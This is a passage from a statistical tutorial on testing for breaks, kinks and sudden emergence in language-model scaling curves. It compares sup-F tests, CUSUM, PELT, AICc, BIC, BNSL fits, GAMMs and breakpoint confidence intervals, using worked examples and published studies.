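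The kink test fails to detect the rise between the fourth and fifth models in the eight-model data. The best single kink is at the third model and lowers the residual sum only from 168.8 to 135.5. *T* is about 2, and an ordinary F test at that location would give *p* = 0.32 even without correcting for the search. The rise looks like two kinks, one upward and one downward, and a line with a single bend can follow only one of them. Casini and Perron warn that a test can lose power when the data contain more breaks than it allows for, sometimes so much that larger breaks are harder to detect. They recommend tests that search for up to five breaks at once. But fitting two breaks between separate lines requires at least nine models if each line is to have three.

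A researcher who looks for a kink should therefore have a reason to expect one. Hansen knew of no test to determine whether a break at an unknown location is a kink or a jump. Hidalgo, Lee and Seo later developed methods valid in both cases (*Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models*, 2017), so researchers can study a break without first deciding which kind it is.

### Seventeen models and two measures

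*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) applies a sup-F test to language models and reports all of the test's components. The benchmark measures skill at designing machine-learning experiments. The model under test proposes experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of how quickly each side reached them.

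Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They left three out of the trend because they were not at the frontier when released. For the other 17, they plotted the logarithm of each measure against release date, so a straight line means steady exponential growth. They computed *F* for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, and judged the largest value against 3,000 artificial series made from the residuals of the single-line fit.

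| Measure and horizontal axis | Largest *F* | Bootstrap *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, by release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier, by general capability | 14.5 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier, by release date | 7.2 | 0.12 |

The compute multiplier has a clear break on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. It doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards. The performance multiplier also has its largest *F* on that date, but the value is not significant, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend for it.

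In that last result, the choice of correction determines whether a test on the 17 models finds a second break. An *F* of 7.2 with 2 and 13 degrees of freedom has *p* = 0.008 in the ordinary F table. It also exceeds the 0.05 threshold in Andrews's tables, which is below 5.9 for a search of this width. A researcher who relied on either table would therefore have reported a second break. However, the bootstrap p-value is 0.12, and multiplying 0.008 by the twelve admissible splits gives 0.09, so neither is below 0.05.

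For the other scan, Jaffe and Sherburn replaced release date with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. This scan also found a break at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. If experimental skill had started improving faster only because models were improving faster at everything, the plot against the index should have been straight.

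The break in the compute multiplier held up well when Jaffe and Sherburn changed their method. They tried several variations, such as different ways of comparing weak models with the human experts, and resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times under each. The largest *F* passed the 0.05 threshold in 82% of resamples when they left out the two newest models, and in at least 91% under every other variation. The earlier trend is less certain because it is based on the six models released before GPT-5.2.

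The test rejects a constant growth rate over the whole period. The residuals from the single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that gradual acceleration would also produce. The contrast between the two measures recalls Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics, since both measures come from the same runs of the same models. However, *p* = 0.12 with 17 models is weak evidence that the performance multiplier has no break, so the contrast may be smaller than the two test results suggest.

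### CUSUM, PELT and training checkpoints

Researchers who study one model during training can have far more data points, because they can save and test checkpoints as often as they like. Many use rules that locate a break without testing whether there is one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how the language model BERT learns grammar and took the break to be the checkpoint where the curve bends upward most sharply. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which studies a mechanism that lets models continue repeated patterns, fits three connected straight lines and takes the first joint as the break. Both rules return a location for any curve, even a straight line with a little noise. Chen and colleagues do have other evidence of a break, because the drop in loss came at a consistent time in three runs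 with different seeds.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is one of the oldest methods for detecting changes. It subtracts the overall average from every observation and keeps a running total of the differences. If the level never changes, the total fluctuates around zero. If the level rises at some point, the total falls steadily until then and climbs back afterwards, so its lowest point marks the change. A test compares the depth of that point with what noise alone would produce.

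PELT (pruned exact linear time) can find several changes at once. It divides the series into segments so as to minimise the total cost,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} C(\text{segment } j)+\beta K$$

where *K* is the number of changes, *C* measures how badly a segment fits a constant level (usually by its residual sum of squares), and β is a penalty for each change. The algorithm moves along the series and works out the best division up to each point from the best divisions up to earlier points. It saves time by discarding earlier points that can no longer be the start of the last segment. Diabaté, Nuel and Bouaziz (2024), in *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm*, note that computing time then grows only in proportion to the length of the series, provided that longer series contain more changes. The penalty determines how readily PELT reports a change,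 but it does not supply a p-value.

Neither method suits a handful of model sizes. Their speed doesn't help when there are only three splits to check, and their basic forms look for changes in a constant level, while scaling curves usually rise throughout. On the eight-model data, the running total falls to −50 after the fourth model, but it would fall to −41 there even if all eight scores lay exactly on the single fitted line. PELT would also divide that straight line in two for any penalty below 854. Diabaté and colleagues point out more generally that algorithms of this type handle a series of values but not a regression on another variable. The methods are better suited to training checkpoints when a score stays at one level for a long time and then settles at another.

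Even there, the number of checkpoints can be small. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to an index of the internal dynamics of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, using 19 checkpoints and at least three per segment. PELT put a change at training step 256, with the index averaging 39.6 before it and 66.0 after it. But the index peaks near 300 after the change. If one of the ten later checkpoints has a value of 300, the other nine average about 40, roughly the same as before the change. One extreme value could therefore account for the whole difference.

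In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) compare methods directly. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on BabyLM, a collection of 100 million words meant to resemble what a child might encounter. At irregular intervals up to step 30,800, they tested it on 67 categories of English grammar. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and they tracked the gap in the model's average surprisal between the two kinds. They looked for the checkpoint at which this gap changed, using a version of CUSUM and the ruptures software library, which offers PELT and a faster approximate search.

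The two methods often gave very different estimates of when the change occurred. For one category about questions (*wh_island*), the estimate was step 350 with CUSUM and step 9,750 with ruptures. For another category (*complex_NP_island*), it was step 28,000 with CUSUM and step 9,750 with ruptures. Across the nine categories in which the model started with the wrong preference and later corrected it, the average estimate was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures.

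The form of CUSUM that Manna and colleagues used may explain part of this. At each checkpoint *t* out of *T*, they subtracted the average gap before it from the average gap after it, then chose the checkpoint with the largest absolute difference. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the difference has variance σ²(1/*t* + 1/(*T* − *t*)), which is greatest near the two ends, where one of the averages covers few checkpoints. Noise alone therefore tends to put the estimate near an end. They left out a small fraction of checkpoints at the edges, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. In 15 of the 23 categories listed as still wrong at the end of training, CUSUM put the change at step 350 or 1,250, among the earliest checkpoints. Some of these estimates may be right, because models change fastest early in training, but ruptures put none of the 15 before step 3,450.

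Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated their groups of categories more clearly. They formed the groups by comparing early checkpoints with late ones, so this criterion was likely to favor a method that finds late changes in the late group. Their conclusion that much grammatical structure forms around steps 5,000 to 7,000 fits the ruptures averages better than the individual CUSUM estimates.

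Checkpoints from one run also depend on one another, because each model is the previous one with more training. If a score is above its trend at one checkpoint, it will probably be above it at the next. Several high or low scores in a row look like a change in level, so a test that assumes independent noise will find too many breaks. *A General Framework For Constructing Locally Self-Normalized Multiple-Change-Point Tests* (2022) gives thresholds for one test at the 0.05 level. With 100 observations, the threshold is 17.5 when neighbouring observations are uncorrelated and 52.9 when their correlation is 0.9. With 300 observations, the thresholds are 18.3 and 39.8, so a longer series narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

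Saving checkpoints more often does not help if the correlation simply fades with distance. For estimating an average level, 100 observations with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours carry about as much information as five independent ones. Saving twice as many checkpoints over the same stretch of training raises the correlation between neighbours to 0.95, so the 200 observations still carry about as much information as five independent ones.

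## Comparing power-law, sigmoid and piecewise fits

The sup-F test cannot distinguish a curve with a break from a smooth sigmoid in the hypothetical family of eight models. Researchers can compare the two directly by fitting both to the same scores and correcting for the better fit that extra parameters usually bring.

### Formulas and parameter counts

The power law with an offset has three parameters:

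$$y=a+bN^{-c}$$

*N* is scale, not its logarithm. When *c* is positive, the score approaches *a* as scale grows. The power-law curve bends in only one direction, even on a logarithmic axis, so it cannot fit a score that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. A sigmoid can fit this pattern with four parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness). Two separate lines with a free break have five parameters: two intercepts, two slopes and the breakpoint.

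Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula, the BNSL. With *J* breaks it is

$$y=a+bN^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{J}\left(1+\left(\frac{N}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$$

With no breaks, this is the power law with an offset. Each break adds three parameters: its location *d*, the change in slope *c*, and *f*, which controls how gradual the change is. A curve with *J* breaks therefore has 3 + 3*J* parameters. The factor in brackets is close to 1 when *N* is far below *d*, and close to (*N*/*d*)^(−*c*), another power law, when *N* is far above it. As *f* shrinks to zero, the transition between the two becomes a corner, so a "break" in this formula is a change in slope, usually gradual, rather than a jump.

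### AICc and BIC on eight models

A fitted curve partly follows the noise in the scores, so it misses those scores by less than it would miss new scores from models of the same sizes. AICc, the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples, estimates how well the curve would predict the new scores. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how probable the observed scores are under a type of curve, averaged over plausible values of its parameters. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large at every scale, the formulas are

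$$\text{AICc}=n\ln\frac{R}{n}+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{R}{n}+k\ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *R* is the residual sum of squares, and *k* is the number of parameters, including the noise variance. Lower values are better, and only differences between curves matter. The curves must be fitted to the same scores in the same units, because a residual sum in percentage points is not comparable with one in log-odds.

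The last term of AICc sets a minimum number of models. A curve with *p* adjustable parameters has *k* = *p* + 1, so the term's denominator is positive only if *n* is greater than *p* + 2. A sigmoid therefore needs at least seven models and a one-break BNSL at least nine. For the BNSL, the denominator is zero with eight models. With seven, the denominator is negative and the term equals −112, so software that does not check the denominator could rank the BNSL far ahead of the other curves.

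AICc requires at least three more scores than the curve has parameters because it measures prediction errors relative to the estimated noise. A curve with many parameters can pass so close to the scores that this estimate is near zero. With two or fewer extra scores, the expected relative error is infinite.

For the eight scores of 4, 6, 5, 9, 28, 31, 30 and 35%, the results are:

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Fewest models for AICc | Residual sum | AICc | BIC |
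|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 5 | 168.8 | 36.4 | 30.6 |
| Power law with offset | 3 | 6 | about 168 | 45.7 | 32.7 |
| Flat step | 3 | 6 | 40.0 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 7 | 15.7 | 45.4 | 15.8 |
| Two lines, free break | 5 | 8 | 10.2 | 97.9 | 14.4 |
| One-break BNSL | 6 | 9 | – | undefined | – |

The flat step fit has one level for the first four models and another from the fifth onward. The two-line fit has the best BIC but by far the worst AICc.

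AICc and BIC rank the fits differently because AICc includes a small-sample correction, which adds 6 for one line, 13.3 for the flat step and 84 for two lines. Without this correction, both criteria would rank two lines first. Their other penalties are almost the same, as AICc adds 2 per parameter and BIC adds ln 8 = 2.08.

Neither AICc nor BIC is reliable with so few models. Two lines would have a lower AICc than one only if they reduced the residual sum of squares by a factor of about 36,000. The actual factor is 17, which is significant under the F test even after correcting for the search, so AICc would miss almost any real break of this kind. BIC favors two lines too easily, because it requires a reduction by a factor of only 2.2. If a single straight line were the truth, noise alone would produce such a reduction 21% of the time at any one split, and between 21% and 63% of the time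 in a search over three splits. The F test is a better guide to whether one line is enough, because it accounts exactly for the small number of residual degrees of freedom.

The AICc and BIC rankings become more similar as the number of models grows. If each curve kept the same average squared error in a family of sixteen models, AICc would be 25.2 for two lines, 26.8 for the sigmoid, 37.4 for the step and 56.8 for one line, which is the same order as BIC gives.

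The comparison between a step and a sigmoid matters more for an emergence claim. With eight models, AICc is 11 points lower for the step, although the step's residual sum of squares is two and a half times as large. This is not evidence of a jump, because the step's AICc is lower only because it has one fewer parameter. BIC is 5.4 points lower for the sigmoid than for the step. It is lower still for two lines, but only by 1.4 points, which corresponds to odds of about two to one in their favor over the sigmoid.

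*The Ignition Index* uses a stricter rule for a similar comparison, with a model's internal layers on the horizontal axis instead of scale. It compares a line, a sigmoid and a step, and treats the data as consistent with both a gradual rise and a true step unless the step's AICc is at least 4 lower than the sigmoid's. The caution is sensible, but the rule depends heavily on the number of observations. A sigmoid can match any step as closely as needed, so the step's AICc can be lower only because its penalty is smaller. If the step has three parameters and the sigmoid four, the difference in penalty is 18.7 with eight observations, falls below 4 with eighteen, and approaches 2 with many more. With eighteen or more observations, no data could satisfy the rule, even data from a perfect step.

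### Likelihood ratios and nested curves

A likelihood-ratio test is another way to compare two curves. Its statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second curve's maximum likelihood to the first's. With normal noise, this equals *n* ln(*R*₁/*R*₂), where *n* is the number of data points and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the residual sums of squares of the first and second curves.

The likelihood-ratio test needs nested curves, meaning that fixing some parameters of the larger curve turns it into the smaller one. A single line is nested in two lines because it is the case where both have the same intercept and slope. With nested curves, the larger one never fits worse. If the smaller one is true, then in large samples the test statistic follows a known distribution (chi-squared), and each extra parameter raises it by about 1 on average. A sigmoid and two separate lines are not nested, since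 neither formula contains the other. Either can fit better, and there is no set of extra parameters whose effect can be subtracted. The ratio expected by chance depends on the particular curve that generated the data.

Nesting is necessary but not sufficient for the chi-squared table to give a valid p-value. A power law is nested in a one-break BNSL because setting the change in slope to zero removes the break. The location and sharpness of the break then have no effect on the curve, and the same problem invalidates the ordinary F table in a search for a break. In the eight-model example, the statistic for one line against two is 22.4. With three extra parameters, the chi-squared table gives a p-value of 0.00005, about 200 times smaller than the corrected value of 0.011 from the F test.

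A researcher can replace the table with a bootstrap like the one for the sup-F test, whether or not the curves are nested, by generating artificial scores from the fitted smooth curve and fitting both curves to each set of scores. This makes the smooth curve the null hypothesis, which is appropriate for testing a claim of emergence.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation measures prediction error directly by fitting each curve to some of the scores and comparing its predictions with the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one language model at a time. Extra parameters need no separate penalty, because a curve that fits noise will tend to predict the held-out scores badly.

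This method can mispredict the models on either side of a jump. If the fourth of the eight models is left out and a flat step is fitted to the other seven, the break could be anywhere between the third and fifth models. The prediction for the fourth is then 5% if the break comes after it and 31% if the break comes before it. The true score is 9%. Leaving out the fifth model creates the same ambiguity. Always putting the break just after the last low-scoring model gives the wrong prediction for the fourth model, and always putting it just before the first high-scoring model gives the wrong prediction for the fifth.

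Under either rule, the step's squared errors over all eight models total 539, compared with 258 for a single straight line. The step's total would be 71 if the break stayed between the fourth and fifth models throughout. Leave-one-out can therefore give the straight line a lower total error even when the step fits the scores much better, because two of the eight predictions are for the models next to the break.

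Another version of the comparison fits each curve to the smaller models and predicts the larger ones, which is closer to what developers want to know. It cannot show a break unless the fitted set includes some models beyond the break. A line through the first four scores predicts 9.5% for the fifth model, which scores 28%. Those four scores contain no information about the rise, whichever curve is fitted to them. The large error shows that the rise was hard to predict, but it does not establish a break, because a smooth curve that steepens suddenly would cause the same error.

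### What a good BNSL fit shows

Caballero and colleagues tested the BNSL by fitting it to results at smaller scales, usually from the region around a single break, and comparing its predictions with held-out results at larger scales. Their tests covered many settings, including language, image recognition, robotics and arithmetic. For the main comparison, they used an existing benchmark of scaling curves and compared the BNSL with four other formulas, three kinds of power law and one that allows a single S-shaped bend.

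In the image part of that benchmark, networks trained on different amounts of data classify pictures of birds, objects and other subjects after seeing a few examples. The BNSL extrapolated best on 69% of these tasks, and its closest rival did so on 14%. On language tasks, the figures were 75% and 10%. For one network learning to recognise 200 kinds of birds from ten examples each, the typical extrapolation error was about 1.8% with the BNSL, 3% with the S-shaped rival and 9% with the power laws. For another network on the same task, the S-shaped rival was slightly better than the BNSL.

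These results weaken the objection that a formula with so many parameters can fit anything. Overfitted curves tend to extrapolate badly, so accurate extrapolation to held-out results is good evidence that many scaling curves bend in ways a single power law does not capture.

It is much weaker evidence that they break suddenly. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve well if it has enough segments. It does not even take many segments to fit an ordinary sigmoid. With one break, *c*₀ = 0 and *c*₁*f*₁ = 1, the formula becomes

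$$y=a+\frac{b}{1+(N/d_1)^{1/f_1}}$$

On a logarithmic axis this is exactly a sigmoid, with steepness *k* = 2.3/*f*₁. (For a rising score, *b* is negative, *a* is the ceiling and *a* + *b* is the floor.) Every sigmoid, however gradual, is therefore a BNSL with one break, so the number of breaks in a fitted BNSL doesn't measure how sudden a transition is. The curve needs a tenfold increase in scale to go from 10% to 90% of its climb when *f*₁ is 0.52, but only a 25% increase when *f*₁ is 0.05. A claim of emergence would need an estimate of *f* with a confidence interval that excludes gradual transitions, and estimating *f* requires several models inside the transition.

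Choosing the number of breaks is also difficult. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers using the BNSL choose this number by cross-validation. It also points out that when an error curve is flat, the error may have nearly reached its minimum or may be about to fall sharply.

Lee and colleagues instead train a neural network on artificial scaling curves, some with up to three breaks, and it returns a range of predictions rather than a single curve. Some of the training curves fall, rise and fall again, and the network may have to predict the second fall from data that end while the error is still rising. When a curve only falls, in several stages, the data given to the network always extend past the last break, because Lee and colleagues considered unexpected later breaks too hard to predict when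 the visible part of a curve ends in a fall. The method can therefore predict that a rising error will start to fall again, but it is not designed to predict a new break in an error curve that is already falling.

### Eight trends against release date

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies held-out prediction to the progress of AI as a whole. It uses four measures of capability:

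- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to scores plotted against release date. One was a straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all other models. A third was a piecewise line, for which Epoch AI used BIC to choose whether to include a breakpoint and where to put it. The remaining five were smooth curves that can bend upward, ranging from a quadratic to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

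Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped single observations or short blocks of data, and repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the models.

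Across the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models included a one-off gain and was two to three times as steep. On its own index, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis had little power to detect a change.

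The evidence for acceleration is fairly strong, because accelerating curves predicted three of the four measures better than a constant rate did. The evidence for a sudden break is weaker. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted each individual measure well. The best-performing fit, a pair of lines, does not estimate a breakpoint, since it separates models by type and both types can be released in the same month. BIC was used to select breakpoints only within the piecewise curve, which did not perform best overall.

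The horizontal axis shows time rather than scale. Models released later may be larger, but they also differ in training data, methods and the amount of computation they use to answer a question. Epoch AI notes several such changes within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A break in this plot could occur even if every developer kept its models the same size. The break therefore supports a claim about the pace of progress but not a claim about emergence, which requires comparing models that differ in little besides scale.

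Comparisons without held-out data are harder to interpret. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. However, they chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The few models with the longest horizons dominate the error on the original scale, while a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model on the logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable, and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

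### Criteria fixed in advance

Researchers who can choose among several curves, criteria and measures of error could look at the results and then pick the comparison that supports their view. Feng and Frank (2026) avoided this in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* by writing down what would count as an adequate power law before they examined the fits.

One study trained small language models, with 14 million and 92 million parameters, on two kinds of text: transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes, and artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. Scale here means the amount of training data, which doubled at each step from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, for eight sizes in total. At each size, the study drew three samples of the text and trained models with three seeds on each sample.

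They then fitted a power law with an offset to the loss on unseen text. To pass, it had to meet five criteria:

- a plausible and precisely estimated exponent that did not depend on where the fitting procedure started;
- an AICc at least 2 points below that of a log-linear curve, and no more than 2 points above that of a log-quadratic one;
- a close weighted fit, without long runs of misses in the same direction;
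- accurate predictions for at least seven of the eight sizes when each was left out in turn;
- consistent estimates from the three samples.

No main fit passed for either kind of text or either model size. For the smaller model trained on home recordings, AICc was 71.9 for the power law and 58.5 for the log-linear curve. The power law's AICc had to be 2 points lower to pass, but it was 13.4 points higher. With eight sizes, the usual AICc formula adds 9.3 points for a third adjustable parameter, so much of the gap may be due to this penalty. The other criteria are therefore more persuasive. The weighted *R*², the share of variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.965, below the required 0.98. In representative leave-one-out checks, only zero to two of the eight predictions were close enough.

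Feng and Frank conclude only that one standard power law does not describe these curves under this training procedure. They do not infer a break, and a log-linear curve has none. Their training settings may also have affected the shape of the curves. When they compared the original settings with seven alternatives, the original settings were not the best in any of 20 cases. Eight sizes would also have been one too few to calculate AICc for a BNSL with even a single break.

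The procedure is useful because the power law could fail it. Researchers testing a claim of emergence could use the same approach with a sigmoid as the null hypothesis, stating beforehand how steep the sigmoid may be, how well it must fit and how accurately it must predict results at the model sizes left out of the fit.

### Smooth curves through leaderboard scores

Pooling many model families is one way around the shortage of models. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on the same tests. Their dataset excludes entries with a recorded size of zero and covers 1,186 models with 10 million to 180 billion parameters, tested on six benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that a 2025 journal paper by Sun and Wang, *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent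 Abilities*, covers this set and another of 4,569 models tested on six harder benchmarks.

Their main tool is a generalized additive mixed model, or GAMM. For each benchmark, the version with both grouping factors has the form

$$\text{score}_i=\mu+s(N_i)+u_{\text{architecture}}+v_{\text{training type}}+\text{noise}$$

The function *s* is a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between a power law and a sigmoid beforehand. It is a sum of many simple curves, with a penalty on sharp bends that stops it from following every score. The random effects *u* and *v* move all the models with the same architecture or type of training up or down together.

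The smooth term was significant at *p* < 0.001 on all twelve benchmarks. The fitted curves were continuous and often U-shaped or wavy. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. None of the curves showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

The p-value is for the null hypothesis that *s* is zero everywhere, meaning that size makes no difference once the statistical model accounts for architecture and training type. A steady rise, a sigmoid, a U-shape or a jump would all lead to rejection, so rejection doesn't identify the curve's shape. With more than a thousand models, even a small departure from a flat line can be highly significant. The result shows only that the curves are not flat, which few people would have disputed.

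The continuity of the curves is not evidence against a jump either, because *s* is continuous by construction. A simple moving average also smooths out jumps. If eight models score 6, 6, 6, 6, 31, 31, 31 and 31%, averaging each score with its two neighbours gives 6, 6, 14.3, 22.7, 31 and 31% for the middle six models, which turns the 25-point jump into a ramp of three equal steps. A GAMM uses a more elaborate smoother, but it also spreads a jump over a range of model sizes. The width of that range depends partly on the penalty and the number of simple curves. The smoother can also add ripples on either side of the jump, so a wavy fitted curve may even result from a jump.

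Pooling families can also hide jumps. If every family acquired an ability suddenly, but at different sizes because their training data differed, the average over all families would rise gradually. Random effects like those in the formula can't correct for this, since they move a family's curve up or down but not sideways. Parameter count also ignores differences in training data between families, which may explain some of the U-shapes.

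The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. In the 2024 data, 63% of the models are fine-tuned versions of existing models, and 54% use the Llama architecture. Many entries are therefore closely related, and treating them as independent makes p-values too small. Only about 2% of the models, roughly two dozen, have 35 to 80 billion parameters, so the upper end of each curve depends on few observations.

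A smoother can still be part of a test for a jump. The researcher adds a step of unknown height and location to the smooth curve, then runs a search and a bootstrap as in the sup-F test, simulating the bootstrap data from the smooth curve without the step. This tests whether the step improves on a flexible curve rather than on a straight line. The test can detect a jump only if there are enough models close to it on both sides, because otherwise the smooth curve can fit the change by bending in the gap between models. The test should also allow a different step location for each model family, so that averaging across families does not hide a jump in one of them.

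## Confidence intervals for the scale at which performance changes

A search such as the sup-F test returns a best-fitting location along with its evidence for a break. Anyone using that location, for instance to decide at what size developers should start checking models for a dangerous skill, needs to know how far off it may be. For most fitted quantities, researchers report the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, but this method usually fails for a breakpoint.

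### Why standard errors fail

The usual standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is shaped like a parabola, a sharper peak gives a smaller standard error.

With two separate lines, the likelihood is piecewise constant in the location of the break. In the eight-model data (scores of 4, 6, 5, 9, 28, 31, 30 and 35%), every break between the fourth and fifth models assigns the same four models to each line, so the residual sum of squares is 10.2 throughout that gap. The likelihood is therefore flat at its maximum, and a standard error based on its curvature would be infinite. The likelihood drops sharply at the fourth model, because any break between the third and fourth models gives a residual sum of squares of 123.1.

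A kink causes a different problem, because the likelihood for its location can have several peaks. For these scores, the best single kink is at the third model, with a residual sum of 135.5, but there is a second local minimum (156.7) at the sixth. Between them, about two thirds of the way from the fourth model to the fifth, a kink fits no better than a straight line. A standard error calculated at the third model therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the kink is near the sixth.

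### Three ways to calculate an interval

Inverting a likelihood-ratio test avoids curvature altogether. It tests each candidate location and keeps those that the data do not reject:

1. Fix the break at a candidate location *c*, fit the rest of the curve, and record the residual sum *R*(*c*).
2. Compare it with the smallest residual sum at any location:

$$LR(c)=n\ln\frac{R(c)}{R_{\min}}$$

3. Keep *c* if *LR*(*c*) is below a threshold.

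The locations that remain form the confidence set, which can have gaps. For a kink, the 95% threshold is 3.84, from the chi-squared distribution. For a jump, *LR* follows a different distribution, and large-sample theory for small jumps gives a threshold of 7.35. Both thresholds are too low with eight models, so the researcher should simulate scores from the curve fitted at each candidate location to see how large *LR* gets by chance.

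For two lines fitted to the eight-model data, *LR* is 19.9 in the gap just below the best-fitting gap and 21.3 in the gap just above it. Both values are well above the cutoff of 7.35, so the confidence set contains only the gap between the fourth and fifth models. For a single kink, *LR* never exceeds 1.8, so the confidence set is the whole range of sizes. This is appropriate because the data give almost no support to any one kink.

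The bootstrap works much as it does for the sup-F test, except that the artificial scores come from the fitted curve with its break, and each round records where the new search puts the break. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded locations form the interval.

For a jump, the bootstrap can give a badly misleading interval. If each round flips the signs of the residuals at random, eight residuals allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In the example, all 256 put the break between the fourth and fifth models, because the jump is about 18 points and no residual is larger than 2. If the software labels each break with the size of the last model below it, every round returns the same number and the interval has zero width. The true break could still be anywhere between the sizes of the fourth and fifth models, so the researcher has to report that whole range.

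A Bayesian posterior is the likelihood at each location multiplied by a prior probability, with the results rescaled to add up to one. If the prior gives the three admissible gaps equal probability and is flat for the line coefficients and the logarithm of the noise level, the gap between the fourth and fifth models has a posterior probability of 98.7%. This is easier to interpret than a confidence set, but the likelihood is flat inside the gap, so the prior alone determines the shape of the posterior there and any single best guess taken from it.

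### The limit set by the spacing of models

None of these methods can locate a jump more precisely than the gap in size between two neighbouring models. If sizes double from one model to the next, the jump in the eight-model example is known only to within a factor of two.

For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the two largest models have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of a factor of 13. A jump at 14 billion parameters and one at 170 billion predict the same eight scores. Testing the models on two million problems instead of 2,000 would not change this, because the uncertainty comes from the missing sizes. A posterior would look more informative than it is, because the location within the gap depends on the prior. The median is 48 billion parameters if the prior is uniform in the logarithm of size and 94 billion if it is uniform in size.

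A sigmoid seems to avoid the limit, because its midpoint can lie anywhere between two models and each position gives a slightly different fit. With the threshold of 3.84, and the eight models numbered 1 to 8, the 95% interval for the midpoint runs from 4.3 to 4.7. If each model is twice the size of the previous one, the model size at the top of the interval is about 1.4 times the size at the bottom.

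But the 3.84 threshold is accurate only for large samples. An F threshold that allows for eight scores and four fitted parameters gives an interval covering the whole gap from 4 to 5. A very steep sigmoid with its midpoint just above the fourth model still fits tolerably, with a residual sum of 28 against 15.7 for the best sigmoid. If the researcher fixes the steepness at its best-fitting value, the interval shrinks to about 4.2 to 4.8, a factor of 1.5. The extra precision comes from assuming how steep the curve is between the two models, where nobody has measured it.

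A kink can be located even when it falls between two tested models. Suppose eight models are evenly spaced in scale, the first four score 25% (chance level), and the next four score 30, 40, 50 and 60%. A line through the upper four scores reaches 25% exactly halfway between the fourth and fifth models. This location is precise if the line really stays straight down to chance level. If the curve rises from chance gradually, it has no kink, and the point where the two fitted lines meet is a property of the fit.

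### Resampling items, runs and groups of runs

A bootstrap interval accounts for only the variation that the resampling simulates. Published scaling studies resample three different things, though two of the examples below estimate an exponent rather than a breakpoint.

Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, estimate a breakpoint in the number of solved examples in the prompt rather than in model scale. They measure accuracy with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples, fit two separate lines at each possible split, and take the split with the smallest residual sum as the point where accuracy levels off. To get a confidence interval, they resample the test questions with replacement 200 times, each time recalculating accuracy at every prompt length and repeating the search. They are right to use the same resampled questions at every length, because an unusually easy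 set raises the whole curve.

This interval measures how much the estimated breakpoint would move with other test questions. It doesn't account for the choice of solved examples, the choice of model, or the spacing of the prompt lengths. The method requires at least two prompt lengths on each side of the breakpoint, so the estimate can take only six values, from 1 to 32, each twice the one before. After calibration, the prompt lengths that Wang and Xia's theory recommends average 2% to 20% above the estimated breakpoints, but estimates spaced this widely can't confirm agreement that close.

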